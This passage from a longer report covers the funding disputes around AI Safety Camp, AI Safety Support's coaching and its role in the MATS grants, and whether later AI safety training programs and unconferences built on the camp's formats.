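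Linsefors replied that Ellen had not accepted any project she would have rejected, and that leads ran their projects with little involvement from the organisers. She doubted that many people stayed away because of Ellen. Habryka said he had heard three or four conversations in which people hesitated for that reason, and that he himself would advise against attending. Applications for AISC10 had risen by about two-thirds, to 405, so any such effect didn't stop the camp from growing. Ellen could still have put off people who already knew the field well, which would affect the quality of applicants more than their number.

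### Whether the camp got worse

By the winter of 2024–25, the organisers were again short of money. With $15,000 they could support ten projects without running a full edition, with $40,000 they could run AISC11 with 25 projects, and with $70,000 they could add a third organiser and ten more projects. Stipends would bring the total to $300,000. They eventually raised $45,115 on Manifund.

During this appeal, Habryka said that many people close to the camp had told him it had become worse because of Ellen's influence. He thought its recent record was negative, though not entirely, and he was not very confident in this view. He also thought its closure would be "marginally good". Bushnaq replied that he was close to the camps too and had heard nothing like that. He asked for details, publicly or privately, and said they might change his decision to donate. Habryka described people's reluctance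 to apply but gave no examples of weaker projects or training. Bushnaq later donated $5,500.

Linsefors suggested several explanations for Habryka's change of mind. The new format might have led him to pay more attention to the projects, the camp might have had fewer projects that he liked that year, or the format might really produce less exciting ones. He had also turned against funding the camp just as money for AI safety became scarce. She argued that the camp got the few projects he liked by accepting many kinds, which also meant accepting many he didn't like.

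Ellen ranked the editions in almost the reverse order to Habryka. He thought the worst were AISC3, when he was burned out, and AISC4, which had to move online at short notice because of the pandemic. He blamed both partly on tiny budgets. Yet Hepburn called AISC3 one of the most pivotal moments of his career and thought it had brought forward his full-time work in AI safety by at least 18 months. Leong said AISC4 had been immensely valuable to him. Alumni can praise an edition even when its organiser thinks it went badly, so their praise is weak evidence that the later camps were as good as the earlier ones.

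Habryka and the alumni were also judging different things. An experienced grantmaker can compare a project plan with many others and has less reason than a grateful participant to be kind about it, but he can't tell from the plan whether the project will lead someone to enter the field. Alumni know more about that, but beginners are poorly placed to judge the quality of their own research. A mediocre project could still have changed someone's career, so both sides may be partly right. They disagree more directly about the quality of the projects. Bushnaq, by then a working researcher, looked briefly at the AISC9 projects and thought they were no worse on average than those in his own edition, which had established mentors. Habryka had looked more closely at the leads for the edition he evaluated.

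Bushnaq concluded that the usual donors had been wrong about the camp "over and over", starting with people who said before AISC1 that training programs were unnecessary. This goes too far, since the LTFF paid for several of the early camps. Both he and Chen were concerned about Linsefors's departure. Bushnaq was "somewhat worried" about how the camp would do without her, though he noted that his own edition had managed without her. Few other remarks in the funding debates concern her personally, and these suggest that some donors saw her as a reason to trust the camp.

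### Who funds the camp now

In 2025 the camp received much more support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $200,000 for the camp, of which $110,000 was a promise to match other people's donations. SFF uses separate panels of evaluators, who evidently disagreed about the camp as much as the commenters had. All of the camp's money came from the three-person Freedom panel, which recommended nothing for MATS. The six-person Main panel recommended $289,000 for MATS and nothing for the camp.

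Two members of the Freedom panel had already endorsed the camp. Nell Watson had donated to the AISC11 appeal and said the camp had supported her projects over several editions. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, had said that if he were to back this kind of program, he would start with the camp, but he attributed much of his good opinion to what others said about it. The panel's support is therefore not a fully independent check on the alumni's testimony.

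In January 2026, Ellen asked donors for $90,000, with a minimum of $20,000, in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*. With 41 days left, the appeal had raised nothing. SFF's match would double the full amount to $180,000, the upper budget in Manifund's *12th edition of AI Safety Camp*. The organisers needed $126,000 for basic costs and wanted the rest to plan further ahead and hire another organiser. According to AI Safety Camp, the amount left to match later fell from $90,000 to $50,000, so donors had probably given about $40,000.

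The LTFF has since closed for reasons unrelated to the camp. EA Funds announced its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, on August 11, 2026 (*Transformative AI Fund*, EA Forum, 2026). In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing lead explained that the managers had other work they considered more valuable, that many other funders had entered the field, and that unusual grants created legal difficulties. He also called the LTFF's record "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement", which fits its dealings with the camp.

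The new fund has a new team, and its scope includes field-building. But EA Funds wants it to focus on early-stage projects, usually with grants below $150,000, and the camp has been running since 2018. The camp could still apply with a new project. About three-quarters of the LTFF's remaining money, some $2.8 million, will go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka started. Funders there choose which evaluators to follow, and Habryka is taking part in the first round, so his opinion may continue to affect the camp's chances. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also planned another round and estimated that it would distribute $20 million to $40 million and announce its recommendations in fall 2026.

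## Coaching, support for MATS and the camp as a model

In its late-2020 announcement, AI Safety Support invited anyone new to the field to book a call with either founder, a much shorter form of help than the camp, which worked with people for months. Linsefors and Hepburn said they didn't have all the answers but could "probably provide you with a better map of the career landscape". They also ran discussion days, kept a list of resources and a calendar of other groups' events, and helped grow a Slack workspace that Andrei Alexandru had created. One channel was for people applying to graduate school, in the hope that students interested in safety would end up in the same programs. The founders were also trying out a mentorship scheme, and accepted third-year PhD students as mentors because the field was so young.

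In *AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey Responses Responses*, Linsefors (2021) replied one by one to people who had told AI Safety Support what would help them. She suggested the camp to those who wanted to do research with someone more experienced. When one respondent wanted a position with lower entry requirements as a stepping stone, she replied that this was "exactly what a PhD is". Another wanted decent pay, job security and visible results. She wrote that junior researchers don't usually get job security and that any research can turn out to be a dead end. If that would make the person unhappy, she advised against doing research.

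In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, Linsefors recalled that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents wanted help that already existed. The estimate is too rough to be much use as a statistic, but it suggests that telling people what was available could help them. She also wrote that she had to leave AI Safety Support a few months after the survey, "under pretty bad circumstances", which she said were not the fault of anyone working there. The survey ran in early 2021 and she was still answering respondents that May, so she probably left around the middle of the year. She had coached there for little more than a year.

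AI Safety Support doesn't seem to have published a count of the people it advised, and there seems to be no study of what they did next. The survey doesn't help here, because most respondents had never dealt with the organisation. Linsefors estimated that half of all respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. The remaining evidence is testimony from individuals. One participant in the April 2021 unconference told AI Safety Support that contributing to the field had been "only a distant fuzzy idea" before the event. When the organisation closed, one user said its list of links was among their favorite guides to the field. The list is the part of this work that is most clearly still Linsefors's own. According to *Lots of Links*, she was still updating it in December 2024, more than three years after she left the organisation.

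### Hepburn's coaching and the comparison with Arkose

Hepburn continued without her. The LTFF gave him $25,000 for six months' salary so that he could keep coaching people one-to-one while the organisation had an "unclear future" (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*, 2021). Evan Hubinger, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, thought Hepburn was doing good work and would have been disappointed to see him take a day job instead, but had no strong view on exactly what he should be doing. Hubinger's reasons were mostly about Hepburn's competence and motivation, so the grant is weak evidence that the calls changed anyone's career.

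By July 2022 the organisation had received $425,000, according to the EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*, made up of the LTFF's $25,000 and $200,000 each from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future Fund, FTX's grantmaking arm. The organisation shut down in July 2023. Hepburn said he was burnt out and that the money had run out while he waited for the LTFF to decide on another grant. A donor who could have funded a full year had hesitated, assuming the delay meant the LTFF had doubts. Days after announcing the closure, Hepburn learned that the LTFF was short of money. The closure is therefore weak evidence about whether the coaching worked.

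Arkose, which called experienced machine learning professionals, kept better records and still closed for lack of funding. Between December 2023 and June 2025 it held one-on-one calls with 311 people, 179 of whom it found by emailing authors of papers at three leading machine learning conferences. Arkose reported that 78% said their first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. But only 52% gave feedback right after that call, so the figure represents about 126 people, or 41% of everyone Arkose called. Those who gave no feedback may have found the call just as useful, or may not have thought it worth commenting on. Arkose applied to all the major funders in the area and got very little feedback, so its closure shows no more clearly than Hepburn's whether the coaching worked.

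Even if everyone had replied, people can't know right after a call how much it will change their career. A commenter asked whether Arkose had tracked later jobs or publications, which would have been better evidence. But Thomas-Walters (2026) points out in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that a new job adds to the field only if the person would not have got there anyway and the employer could not have hired someone equally good.

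Thomas-Walters examined 17 training programs, including the camp, and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. AI Safety Support would have struggled to make one, since it offered calls to anyone and had no rejected applicants. Arkose was better placed because it chose whom to email. It could have contacted a random half of the suitable authors and checked a few years later whether more of them were working on safety than in the other half.

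### The grants for MATS

The largest grants to AI Safety Support were for MATS. Open Philanthropy recommended about $6.6 million for them from November 2022 to October 2024, more than 15 times what the organisation had raised for itself by July 2022.

| Awarded | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 | $1,538,000 | third MATS cohort |
| Jun 2023 | $1,240,840 | fourth cohort |
| Nov 2023 | $732,631 | winter 2023–24 program |
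| May 2024 | $2,381,609 | MATS 6.0 and 7.0 |
| Oct 2024 | $709,567 | extension for up to ten mentors and scholars |

The grant descriptions don't specify what AI Safety Support did. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* (2022) mentions a "collaboration" with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, to which MATS then belonged, and Open Philanthropy used the same word for the fourth cohort. For the following winter, Open Philanthropy named a different partner, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), and gave it a separate $2,641,368 for working with AI Safety Support on MATS. The descriptions of the two 2024 grants, Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) and Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2024), name no partner.

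AI Safety Support was most likely a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives grants on a project's behalf and handles its finances and legal obligations. One user thanked Hepburn for providing this service. Hepburn said in his closure notice that AI Safety Support Ltd, the Australian charity, would continue to support several other projects. This would explain why $3.8 million of the MATS money arrived after the coaching had ended. The organisation may also have handled some of the program's operations, but there is no clear evidence that it did.

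MATS's *Financial Transparency* names only BERI as its sponsor before 2024 and says that MATS Research is now an independent charity. AI Safety Support stayed involved for some time after MATS became independent. In June 2024, a month after AI Safety Support received a grant for MATS 6.0 and 7.0, MATS received $3,382,029 directly for the same two rounds, according to Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024). MATS's list of donations for 2024 includes two payments totaling exactly this amount from Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name, and about $1.5 million from BERI, but nothing from AI Safety Support. So AI Safety Support probably paid for parts of the program directly instead of passing the money on to MATS.

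Linsefors had left AI Safety Support more than a year before the first of these grants arrived. She had helped to found the organisation, and without it Hepburn might have had no charity to offer MATS. But that charity may have been a new legal entity. The founders had registered an incorporated association, and the LTFF had paid "AISS Inc", whereas the charity that continued after the coaching ended was a limited company. MATS also had BERI as a host, so another host could probably have taken over AI Safety Support's share.

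For these reasons, she can claim little credit for MATS's results through AI Safety Support. The same results may also be counted more than once. Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, but the camp also lists it among its alumni successes. Hepburn has a better claim than she does to credit for the sponsorship work, which he continued at Ashgro. In Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, the coordinator of the website AI Safety Info says that Ashgro made the project possible by shielding it from bureaucracy.

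### Whether later programs copied the camp

As far as Thomas-Walters could tell, the camp is the oldest of the 17 programs in the audit. Later organisers could have learned from it, but no founder of MATS, SPAR or LASR Labs seems to have said publicly that they modelled their program on it.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, looks the most similar. LessWrong's *SPAR Program* describes it as part-time and remote, like the camp, though it pairs newcomers with established researchers. But SPAR grew out of a student group at UC Berkeley. Its mentors saw Berkeley students' applications before anyone else's, and students could earn research credits through Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor. The group started its reading group only in the fall of 2022, so SPAR's first round was probably in early 2023, when AISC8 was trying the research-lead format for the first time. SPAR's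 founders might have seen the camp's plans, but they could not yet have known how well the format worked. A part-time program also suits students with classes, so the founders could easily have arrived at the idea themselves.

LASR Labs, formerly AI Safety Hub Labs, also uses small teams, but its participants work full-time in London under an experienced supervisor. Each team of four spends 12 weeks writing a paper. In its call for winter 2027, LASR Labs lists MATS, PIBBSS, Pivotal and ERA as similar programs, but not the camp. This suggests that LASR Labs now sees itself as closer to the selective fellowships, though the camp may still have influenced its founders.

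MATS is the least like the camp. It was funding its third cohort before AISC8 began, so it can't have taken its basic design from the research-lead format. It could have learned from earlier camps, but Linsefors called the two "very different programs doing very different things". That difference helps her argue that MATS doesn't make the camp unnecessary, but it also weakens the case that the camp was a template for MATS.

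There is better evidence that people moved from the camp to other programs. Besides BlueDot's co-founder, *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* lists one alumnus who took a job at MATS and one at Apart Research, another of the programs that Thomas-Walters examined. They may have brought ideas from the camp, but the list doesn't show whether they did, or whether they had any say in how those programs worked.

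Other programs clearly haven't followed the camp in commissioning an outside assessment and publishing it in full. Thomas-Walters found that it was the only one of the 17 to have done so. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp probably did this because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programs had less reason to. He also said that Open Philanthropy had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. Linsefors said the camp's motive was to test the organisers' own beliefs, but its need for money could have been a motive too.

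### The later unconferences

Organisers openly continued one of Linsefors's formats, the unconference. In May 2024, Horizon Omega ran a virtual one in partnership with AI Safety Camp. Horizon Omega's *Virtual AI Safety Unconference 2024 retrospective* thanks Linsefors and the camp "for starting the series" and for paying some of the team's stipends. The event was the AISC9 project that received the LTFF's $10,000.

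Horizon Omega built on Linsefors's format by adding prizes and an algorithm that scheduled sessions around people's preferences and availability. The program had 40 sessions, about as many as in 2023. Registrations rose from roughly 280 to 400, but only about 140 to 150 people joined the event's Discord server, and Horizon Omega estimated that 60 to 100 took part in the sessions.

Only 19 people answered the survey after the event. About two of them called it "a game changer for my career or otherwise", and four said it was significantly more valuable than what they would otherwise have done. Twelve thought it was somewhat better, and one considered it a waste of time. With so few replies, the survey can't show how the event affected most participants. The organisers wanted more senior researchers at the next one and thought their system for matching participants had been weak. Linsefors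 can take some credit for the format and for helping to start the series, but Horizon Omega's team did much of the work to keep it going.
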